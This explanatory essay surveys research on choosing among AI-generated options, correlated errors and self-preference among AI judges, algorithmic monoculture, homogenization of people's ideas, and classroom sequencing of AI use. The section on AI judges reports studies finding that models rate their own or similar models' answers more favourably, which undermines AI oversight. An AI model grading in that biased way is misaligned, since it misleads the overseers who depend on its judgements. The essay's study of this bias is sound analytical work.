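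AI systems can also supply more options than people can compare. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a case study of novices making music, the number of AI-generated options often overwhelmed participants. One found a promising beat on the fifth attempt and disregarded the rest. Another recalled that every idea seemed good at first. In the formula, more options increase mₙ, but they may also increase τ if the evaluator gives each one less attention.

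*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can make good use of a large AI-generated pool. The study gave 148 teams of three people a product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review the result. Teams that could use an AI system during the search had about 20 ideas to choose from and submitted fewer than three, while teams without AI had four to choose from. Experts rated the work of the teams with AI 0.49 points higher.

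Other teams had the same AI system for the same length of time, but only during selection. They submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in rated creativity. Huang and colleagues suggest that teams submit late ideas without comparing them with the others because they have no time to do so. So the librarian should collect all the plans before choosing among them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of having AI early came from selection, since the AI system may also have supplied better ideas or improved the teams' own.

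### A pool that is better on average

A smaller gain from selection may not matter if the AI-generated options are better on average. In the example, the librarian gains 0.82 points by choosing among independent plans and 0.21 by choosing from the pool. The two sources therefore give equally good results if the average pooled plan is 0.61 points better than the average independent one. If it is better by more than that, the librarian should use the pool.

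In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy products proposed by students and by GPT-4. The average was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas, 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's, and 49.3 per cent for GPT-4's when the model had seen examples of successful ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas among the 400. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the result, because ratings hardly changed when an AI system rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style.

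The formula expresses the lead in standard deviations. If the true quality of ideas had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, GPT-4's lead would be 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, enough to at least break even. A worse evaluator needs a smaller lead because they gain less from selection in the first place. A lead of 0.2 would be enough for someone whose judgments were as noisy as those of the groups in Girotra and colleagues' study.

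However, an idea that is rated highly as a proposal may disappoint once it is carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored human and AI-generated research ideas after the ideas had been carried out. The human ideas scored significantly higher overall when each of the 181 reviews was counted separately, but the difference was not significant when the scores were averaged for each of the 43 ideas. This is weak evidence that human ideas are better, but it is a reason not to assume that a lead in early ratings will last.

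The librarian can also combine sources. Terwiesch and colleagues found that using models from several companies, or giving a model different personas or design constraints, made the ideas almost as varied as those from people. If such methods reduce ρ without lowering the average, the librarian gets most of the advantages of both sources. Adding Answer E to four AI-generated plans would probably help too, because a colleague wrote it without seeing them.

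### Agreement that adds little

The second use of several answers is to see whether they agree. Suppose the librarian asks whether the shorter hours caused most of the fall in visits, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. Two advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time on such questions, both say yes.

If the advisers are independent, both will be right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They will therefore agree 58 per cent of the time, and when they do, the librarian can be 84 per cent confident that they are right (49/58).

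Now suppose the second adviser copies the first 80 per cent of the time and otherwise judges independently. The calculation becomes

both right: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.658

both wrong: 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258

confidence when they agree: 0.658 ÷ (0.658 + 0.258) = 72 per cent

One adviser alone would have justified 70 per cent confidence, so the second adds almost nothing. A librarian who assumes the two are independent will be overconfident by 12 percentage points.

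The error grows with the number of advisers. If five independent advisers all say yes, the librarian can be 99 per cent confident. If the last four each copy the first 80 per cent of the time, the librarian can be only 77 per cent confident. Dissent is more informative than agreement, because an adviser who disagrees cannot have been copying. If one of those four disagrees with the other advisers, confidence in the majority falls to 57 per cent.

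AI systems do not need to copy one another for this to happen, because learning the same mistakes has the same effect. Researchers can estimate how many independent opinions a group of judges is worth from the average correlation between their errors, here also called ρ:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of those items may have been unusually hard, though. At that correlation, the formula behind the 2.2 estimate never gives more than about 2.6 independent judges, however many AI judges are added.

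*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of AI models and instructions as judges and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than rewording the instructions.

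Asking one system the same question five times may help even less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a trained model might fail on a particular case. One is chance in the training process, which training again on the same data can correct. The other is that the data contained nothing relevant, in which case every retrained model will probably fail in the same way. The paper's proofs concern programs that sort cases into two classes, but the distinction is useful for chatbots too. If a chatbot happened to overlook the loans figure, a second attempt may catch it. If the real cause was a local bus change that no one told the chatbot about, all five answers may give the opening hours as the cause.

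### AI judges that resemble the answers

If the librarian has an AI judge choose among the five plans, the judge may share the errors of the systems that wrote them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine AI judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model, correcting for how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance.

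Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models also tended to be more like the judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41.

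A judge will accept any mistake that it makes itself, so this need not be favouritism. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. This is a problem for the ladder of AI graders described earlier, in which each system has to recognise a better one.

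Other researchers have tested whether AI judges favour their own answers. A judge may score its own answers higher because they really are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate, trusted judgements of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) made a similar adjustment and found that several GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and a small Llama model underrated its own answers.

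Newer models still show some bias towards their own answers and those of related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's replies were unacceptable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 per cent, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

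AI judges can also miss differences that people notice. Huang and colleagues had ten leading models rate the proposals from the teams in their study. The ratings reflected the benefit of having AI, but not the smaller benefit when teams got it late. An organisation that uses AI both to produce ideas and to judge them might therefore never learn that it introduced AI too late.

The librarian should at least avoid using the system that wrote Answer B to judge it. A judge from another company is better, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough if the two models make similar mistakes.

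### When a whole group uses one pool

A better average can make up for the loss in selection when one librarian is choosing, but a group also loses the chance to learn from different attempts. Suppose twenty towns have the same problem, and the pool's average is 0.61 points higher than that of independent plans, so that each town expects to do equally well from either source. If every town collects five independent plans and picks one to try, the towns will try twenty different plans, and the best should be about 2.4 points above the ordinary average. If all the towns choose from the same five pooled plans, the best they can find is on average about 1.1 points above it (0.61 from the pool's higher average and 0.52 from choosing the best of five).

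This matters if towns can see and copy what worked elsewhere, and if a plan that works in one town works in others. About one time in six, the part of quality that the pooled plans have in common will be at least 0.9 points below its average, and all twenty towns that share the pool will do worse together.

Using the same AI system to rank the plans makes the problem worse. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that when many people use one model both to propose ideas and to rank them, their choices become correlated. If the model always ranks evening opening first and telephoning lapsed visitors second, towns may never find out whether telephoning works better.

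Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to everyone using one algorithm. A shared algorithm could recommend uncertain options so that everyone learns more, but its users have little reason to want that. A council, for example, has little reason to spend £40,000 on a plan that looks second best so that other towns can learn from the result. Towns with different lists of plans would try different plans, and so explore without intending to.

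### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

A shared source can do harm even if nobody is trying to learn from anyone else. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two human evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

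Their proof relies on two conditions about how rankings go wrong:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings have different people at the top, the top person in either ranking is better on average than the second. The firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than by taking the runner-up from the one its rival used.
- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a strong candidate behind.

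Suppose the algorithm starts out as accurate as the human evaluators and gradually improves. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does only as well as a firm that keeps its own evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. Such a firm does worse than it would if both used human evaluators, because a rival with the algorithm takes better candidates. Once the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it.

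The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the two firms' combined result was about 4 per cent lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the human evaluators, everyone gains by using it.

The result also depends on the kind of noise in the rankings. With three candidates, it holds for the bell-shaped noise in Thurstone's model. But in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm of this kind. The two models make almost the same predictions about pairs, so it would be hard to tell from pairwise comparisons which one applies. With a third kind of noise and 15 candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing a ranking could be better than using an equally accurate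 independent one.

The model applies only when one person's choice removes an option for everyone else. It does not apply directly to the librarian's plans, because two towns can both reopen their libraries in the evening. It would apply if both towns wanted to hire the same events manager.

In a later paper, Raghavan and Hedden conclude that using a single algorithm is less of a problem than critics have supposed. They point out that human evaluators don't make independent mistakes either, since many overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Firms can also look for information the shared algorithm lacks if it would give them an advantage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

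Hedden and Raghavan also show that a shared algorithm can combine independent judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms that all used one noisy estimate of each candidate, firms that each used their own, and firms that all used the average of those separate estimates. The shared average gave the best results, followed closely by the separate estimates and then, further behind, the single estimate. But someone still has to collect the separate information and make the estimates to average, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this would be practical.

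## How seeing AI options changes people's own ideas

People who choose from a shared pool of AI options can still add one of their own by thinking for an hour. But if a librarian has five AI plans to choose from, the librarian's own plan is independent of them only if it was written before reading them. A librarian who first reads five plans that mostly recommend longer opening hours may well write another that recommends the same thing.

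### What an example does to the next idea

Reading an example brings related ideas to mind, which is one reason people ask for examples. Answer A mentions schoolwork, which might remind the librarian that the secondary school has closed its own study room. But an example can also block ideas. When someone is trying to remember an actor's name, a wrong name may keep coming back and make the right one harder to recall. Similarly, seeing an example can narrow a designer's own ideas, an effect called fixation.

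Experiments on fixation go back to *Design Fixation* (1991). David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem, such as making a spill-proof cup, and showed some of them a flawed sample solution. Those who saw it reproduced more of its features, including the flaws. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes the effect to memory. Designers easily recall an example's surface features and reuse them in their next attempt, so they copy how good work looks without copying what makes it good.

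Examples can still be useful. The same paper reviews research on design contests and finds that when entrants can see the leading entries, average quality is higher but originality is substantially lower.

AI examples may cause more fixation than some other kinds. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed an avatar for a chatbot. Those who used an AI image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used an image search engine or had no help. Both tools supplied pictures, so seeing pictures cannot by itself explain the difference.

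An example can also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. The dietitians described earlier added formatting to their criteria for a good answer after reading AI outputs. Once the librarian has read Answer A, she may similarly judge plans by whether they restore lost visits for £40,000. A half-formed idea about making the library useful to people who never visited would then seem bad, though it might just address a different question.

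Finally, a decent example makes further thought less rewarding. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, a theoretical paper, argues that people lose the motivation to explore when the first AI suggestion is already good. A short calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose the quality of the librarian's own ideas follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the librarian already has an idea that is *z* points above average, thinking of one more and keeping the better of the two brings an average gain of

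gain = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is again the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The gain is 0.40 points for someone who already has an average idea and 0.08 points for someone who already has an AI plan one point above average. If a point is worth 2,000 visits a year, those gains are about 800 and 170 visits a year.

If the extra idea takes a day's work, one librarian may be right to stop, even though the towns as a group then explore fewer plans. Mikeda compares variety to a public good that each person has little reason to maintain. The calculation assumes that the AI plan is a point above average, but a polished plan that only seems better reduces the motive to search just as much.

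### How much more alike people's work becomes

The best-known experiment on AI and creative writing is by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024). *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated individual stories higher when the writers had access to AI-generated story ideas, particularly when the writers were less creative. The stories also became more alike.

Later experiments have mostly found the same effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334, so average similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI than without it. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a score from the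 AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. The figure combines different tasks and measures, so a council can't use it to predict how many ideas it would lose.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It found no strong evidence that the effect differed among the other three kinds of task, which were open-ended lists of uses for an object, writing and visual art. The library question is a defined problem, so it probably belongs to the group with the strongest effect.

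These results may reflect AI-written text in people's work rather than people thinking alike. In a 2024 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Most of the effect came from the text the model contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

AI editing can also make essays more alike in some ways without changing what their writers think. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays in three ways. The variance in how the essays linked their parts fell by 70 to 78 per cent, but the essays varied more in their range of perspectives. More specific instructions also made them vary more in the depth of their arguments. No students took part in the rewriting, so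 the study measured changes in the texts rather than in students' thinking, despite the paper's title.

Testing people after they stop using AI would give better evidence that their own ideas change. Some studies in the meta-analysis did this with new creative tasks, and their results suggest that the similarity carries over. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies. If the effect is real, a librarian who spends the morning reading AI plans may still be influenced by them when working without the chatbot that afternoon.

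### The college admissions essays

The largest study of real writing is *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by a group that includes Moon, Kushlev and the psychologist Adam Green. It compared application essays by 372,793 people before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The essays came from four US universities, according to *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, one of the other titles under which the same research has appeared.

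The essays written after ChatGPT's release used a wider variety of words than the earlier ones but expressed a narrower range of ideas, both within each essay and between essays. Raters still judged the later essays more creative. The varied wording explained the higher ratings and outweighed the effect of the narrower ideas, even when raters considered many essays together. A council could likewise mistake varied wording for varied ideas when comparing three plans that propose to "restore", "reinstate" and "extend" the evening service.

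A comparison over time cannot show which applicants used AI or rule out other causes. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. That could have changed the subjects people chose, and the trends were strongest among minority applicants. The group therefore ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI also made the words more varied and the ideas less varied. These experiments make AI a likely cause of at least part of the change but do not show how much.

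### Whether the missing ideas were any good

Homogenization would be harmless, or even useful, if it only removed bad ideas. Green's group tested this in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). They measured how far each human answer lay from the clusters of AI answers to the same question, then checked whether the more distant answers were worse.

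Responses further from the AI clusters were not worse on any of nine measures. Admissions essays further from the clusters scored higher for creativity, and the applicants who wrote them had slightly better test scores and college grades. In a second task, students advised a woman whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. Answers further from the clusters were more original and about equally good overall. In a third task, which asked for unusual uses for a brick or a knife, distance from the clusters made no clear difference to originality.

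The essay results have two weaknesses. All the writers had won a place and enrolled, and unsuccessful essays might also have been far from the AI clusters. The creativity scores came from an AI model trained on experts' judgements. The roommate task had neither problem, since it included human ratings and did not select people by how well they had answered. But in that task the more distant answers were more original without being better, and quality matters more than originality to a library with £40,000 to spend.

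The study also compared 193 people who thought of uses for a fork unaided with 100 who worked with GPT-4. The unaided answers were more varied, and those least like the AI-assisted answers were no less original than the other unaided ones. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### When AI adds variety

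Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and others in which seeing many AI-generated examples made people's ideas collectively more diverse, but did not make individual ideas significantly more creative. The comparison group saw examples from earlier participants, so this result is compatible with the finding that AI narrows people's ideas compared with seeing no examples at all.

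AI can also add variety if its ideas are new to the group. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for what happens as more people adopt the same system. Diversity is the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the system,

diversity = (1 − x)²U + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

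U is the average difference between two unaided answers, A between two AI-assisted answers, and M between one of each. Each is multiplied by the chance of picking that kind of pair.

The first few people to use AI raise diversity if AI-assisted answers differ from unaided ones (M) more than unaided answers differ from one another (U). The table uses invented values, with U at 0.60 and A at 0.30.

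| Share of people using AI | Diversity if M is 0.55 | Diversity if M is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Three quarters | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In both cases, most of the loss comes after half the people have adopted the system. A town that hears about the first few AI-assisted libraries may therefore correctly conclude that they have added something new, but be wrong about what will happen when every library uses AI.

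Nguyen and colleagues estimated the real values from short stories and scientific hypotheses, collecting 50 answers for each of eight tasks and each way of working. As AI adoption rose, average quality improved but diversity generally fell, most steeply when people simply copied the AI answer. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working without AI suggested that an artist was erasing them, that a cloud was drifting past, or that aliens were draining their energy. The AI examples involved a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

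Diversity fell less when people and the AI system both contributed, but it was still lower than in unaided work. More interaction between person and system also reduced the loss, as did using a mix of models and personas instead of one.

### Rewards and the division of labour

Participants in an experiment may accept the first AI suggestion because they have no reason to do more. Jo and Raghavan tested this in two randomized trials (*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026). In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half had an AI assistant. Within each group, half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality.

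Among people with an AI assistant, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work. The difference was statistically significant for the pitches but not in the smaller trial with stories. The rewarded group kept using the assistant but copied less of its text, and much of the added variety seems to have come from their own edits. Their work was still less varied than the work of people writing alone, and its technical quality was somewhat lower.

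Competition may also have contributed to the effect, because only the most original entries could win the first bonus, while anyone who met a standard could earn the second. Still, the trials show that the amount of homogenization depends partly on what people think they are working for. For example, if a council asks ten librarians for "a good plan", they have no reason to avoid the obvious one.

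People more familiar with AI relied more on its suggestions, and their work was more alike. Experience with chatbots does not seem to teach people to avoid the common answer, perhaps because they never see what other users get.

It also matters which part of the work a person does. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and a set of AI agents wrote stories in stages. One contributor made a plan, another wrote a draft, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Each saw only the writing prompt and the previous stage's output. Stories by AI agents alone scored higher for creativity than stories by people alone but were less diverse.

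The researchers then gave people a single role in a chain that AI agents otherwise ran. Human writers and reviewers added relatively little diversity, while human revisers and planners added much more. Revisers lowered the stories' creativity ratings, but stories with human planners were rated as creative as those from the all-AI chain.

The plan may have mattered so much because people and AI agents edited differently. AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it. An unusual human plan could therefore survive several rounds of AI work, whereas a human draft began from a plan that an AI agent had already chosen. The exact ranking of roles is uncertain because the experiment had only 21 to 24 complete chains for each arrangement and non-expert judges rated the stories. For the library, the experiment suggests that the librarian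 should decide what the plan is about and let an AI system help write it, instead of asking for a plan and editing the result.

### Thinking before seeing the AI output

If examples cause fixation, people who think before seeing any should keep more of their own ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

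The people who thought first submitted ideas that were less similar to the AI's, with an average similarity score of 0.65 against 0.90. They also felt more ownership of the result, rating it 5.0 out of 7 against 4.0, and were more confident of their creativity. They submitted more ideas on average, 5.6 against 3.9, but neither this difference nor the difference in how varied each person's ideas were was statistically significant, and nobody rated the quality of the ideas.

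The lower similarity is weaker evidence against fixation than it seems. People who write three ideas before seeing the AI output can't have copied them from it, so the average similarity would fall even if the AI output determined everything they wrote afterwards. A stronger test would compare only the ideas people wrote after seeing the AI output. The study also did not test whether different people's ideas became more or less alike.

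In a larger experiment, Su and colleagues had 398 people write essays about the four-day working week from the same four research summaries. One group had no AI. The second had an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third started with a chatbot tutor and could have the system write text only after stating a position and an argument for it. The fourth also started with the tutor, but the writing function was set to unlock at a time copied from someone in the third group, regardless of what the writer had done. Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages without help.

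| Measure | No AI | Chatbot throughout | Writing unlocked by an argument | Writing unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Spread of essays by meaning | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Having to make an argument first reduced copying compared with the ordinary chatbot, but so did the delay alone. This makes it hard to attribute the reduction to thinking, because many people in the fourth group, which only had the delay, had done little of it. When the writing function unlocked for them, 16 of 60 still had an empty page. About a third of that group never got the function, partly because of a timer fault, which also makes the comparison less exact.

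In Su and colleagues' study, thinking first had no significant effect on people's sense of ownership, control or satisfaction. This conflicts with Qin and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues asked several questions about authorship and responsibility, while Su and colleagues asked whether people would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name. People may be comfortable doing that even if they don't feel they wrote the essay.

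The essays were about equally spread out in all four groups, though the researchers did not formally test the differences. By comparison, 100 essays that the AI system wrote alone had a spread of only 0.065. The similar spread across the four groups may be evidence that the ordinary chatbot did not homogenize people's work, but the essays in that group had moved towards the AI essays on the main dimension of meaning. People also used the chatbot very differently. Nearly three in ten of their essays contained no passage of eight or more words from it, while others consisted largely of its text. As in the formula above, a mixture of AI-like and human essays can be as spread out as human essays alone, but the spread would narrow if the remaining writers started copying too.

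Those who had to make an argument first judged the passages faster than the chatbot group and about as accurately overall. When they spotted a flaw, they classified it correctly 90 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for the chatbot group. But across all the faulty passages, they were not significantly better at both finding and classifying flaws. Forming an argument may have taught them the source material. If so, the librarian should also need less time to see what is missing from Answer B after working out why visits fell.

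Neither experiment had people rate the quality of the work. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) scored essays and found that the best time to introduce AI depended on how long people had to write. Under time pressure, people who had AI from the start wrote the best essays, and those who got it late gained little. With enough time, late access best preserved performance compared with having no AI, while people who had AI from the start tended to write worse essays.

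Nguyen and colleagues found that answers scored higher when a person wrote a draft and the AI system finished it than when the system wrote the draft and the person finished it. But starting with a human draft took about as long as working without AI.

People can also get AI help too late to use it well. In the product-design experiment described earlier, teams that had AI while searching for ideas did better than teams that received it only when selecting them. The librarian could avoid both problems by spending the first half-hour studying the visits and loans figures without AI, writing down two or three possible plans, and then asking the chatbot for plans while there is still time to compare them all. If a council meeting were twenty minutes away, starting with the chatbot would probably be better.

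## Teaching students to form ideas before they consult AI

A librarian with a deadline can consult a chatbot at whatever stage produces the best plan. A teacher also wants students to be able to answer a different question next year and judge their own answer. One lesson on the library question could work towards both goals. The teacher gives 24 students the figures for visits and loans, the change in opening hours and the £40,000 budget, then asks what the library should do first.

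| Step | What happens | Minutes | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private answers | Each student writes a recommendation, two reasons and one fact that would change their mind, without AI or talking | 15 | Students adopt the first idea they meet |
| 2. Pooling | The teacher reads out every answer without names, and nobody comments | 10 | A few confident speakers crowd out other ideas |
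| 3. AI options | The teacher adds four AI answers and labels them | 5 | The class mistakes one common AI idea for wide agreement |
| 4. Comparison | Students choose between pairs of answers and write down their grounds | 20 | The most polished answer wins |
| 5. Revision | Each student keeps, changes or replaces their own answer | 15 | Students cling to their first idea |
| 6. Note | Each student records what changed and why | 10 | Students lose track of which ideas were theirs |

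The evidence for this lesson comes from studies of its separate steps, and many of those studies used questions with right answers.

### Writing before asking

People remember material better if they produce it themselves. In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed people either a complete pair of words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or the first word and the first letter of the second. People remembered the words they had completed better than those they had only read. In 2007, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of this generation effect and found an average advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations. Recalling a word is very different from working out why visits fell, so this evidence is only indirect. It suggests that students who have written about the loans figure will be more likely to remember it when they read Answer B.

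Research on productive failure, in which students try a problem they can't yet solve before the teacher explains how to solve it, is closer to the lesson. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried first did about 0.36 standard deviations better than those who had the explanation first, so the average student in the first group would outscore about 64 per cent of the second. An article in Times Higher Education lists the subjects as mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. In those subjects, the teacher can explain a correct method after a failed attempt. The library question has no such method, and the AI answers students see after their attempt may be wrong.

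Some researchers think beginners learn more from worked examples, because struggling with an unfamiliar problem can overload them. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, points out that both sides expect the learner to do some of the work. A worked example helps only if students explain it to themselves and later solve problems alone. A chatbot that supplies the whole plan lets them skip that work. This agreement doesn't settle whether students should study an example or write their own plan first. A student could learn a lot by studying Answer A, explaining it and then writing a plan. The argument for writing first is stronger when the teacher also wants varied ideas, because students can fixate on examples they have seen.

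Some trials have directly tested having students attempt a problem before they use AI. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, gave statistics students a problem slightly beyond what they had learned. One group had to answer written questions about it before using ChatGPT, while the other could use ChatGPT immediately. Among the 60 students in the analysis, those who answered the questions first averaged 91.9 on the final test, and those with immediate access averaged 78.6.

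The difference is 1.5 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for one class session. The written questions pointed students towards ideas the test covered. The researchers also excluded students who left those questions blank, which could have removed less motivated students from the first group only.

*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of AI across academic subjects, describes a mathematics experiment which suggests that trying a problem and then reading an explanation helps students more than either does alone. Students who tried practice problems and then read an AI explanation got 65 to 70 per cent right on a later test. Those who saw the answer first and then an ordinary AI explanation got 50 to 55 per cent, and those who tried first but got no explanation scored 52 to 55 per cent. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have chosen the worse method, because the students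 who did best on the test got just 35 to 40 per cent right during practice, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for those who had seen the answers.

Other trials give less support to delaying AI. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026), 105 students read three texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on them. One group could always use a chatbot, one never could, and a program decided when the third could use it, usually after the students had struggled for a while. On a later test without AI, the average scores out of eight were 4.03 with constant access, 5.11 with timed access and 5.25 with none. Students with timed access made 2.5 requests each on average, against 11.3 for those with constant access, and 43 per cent of them never used the chatbot. They may have learned more than the constant-access group because they used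 AI less, rather than because they used it later.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a larger study in which 552 adults practised judging health claims. Some saw an AI system's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them returned to judge new claims without an AI answer, and the researchers found no advantage for seeing the evidence first. The estimate slightly favoured seeing the AI answer first. The AI answers were always correct during practice, so seeing them first may have done less harm than it would with a less reliable system.

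AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test right afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

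So a first attempt does not reliably raise later test scores, and the timing experiments gave only weak evidence that it makes ideas more varied. The lesson also asks students to write first so that their unaided answers are on paper. Those answers go into the pool however students' thinking changes afterwards. Dennis Magliozzi, an English teacher quoted by Education Week (2025), applies the same rule to students who use AI as a writing partner: "you have to show up to the table having written first."

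### Pooling without discussion

Groups that talk usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, so a class discussion may be a poor way to collect ideas. A 1958 Yale study found that people working alone produced about twice as many ideas as groups did, after researchers combined the individuals' lists. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) ran four experiments to find out why, which they reported in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*.

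Researchers tested three explanations for why groups did worse than individuals. People in groups might leave the work to others, worry about what others think, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. Making people individually accountable helped, but most of the difference between groups and individuals remained. Worrying about others' opinions reduced output when people worked alone, but a further experiment found little evidence that this was the main reason groups did worse.

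In the last experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas aloud. Some had to wait until nobody else was talking, as they would in a group, while others could speak at any time. Those who had to wait produced about half as many ideas or fewer. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that waiting accounted for most of the loss. Writing avoids the wait because 24 students can all write at once.

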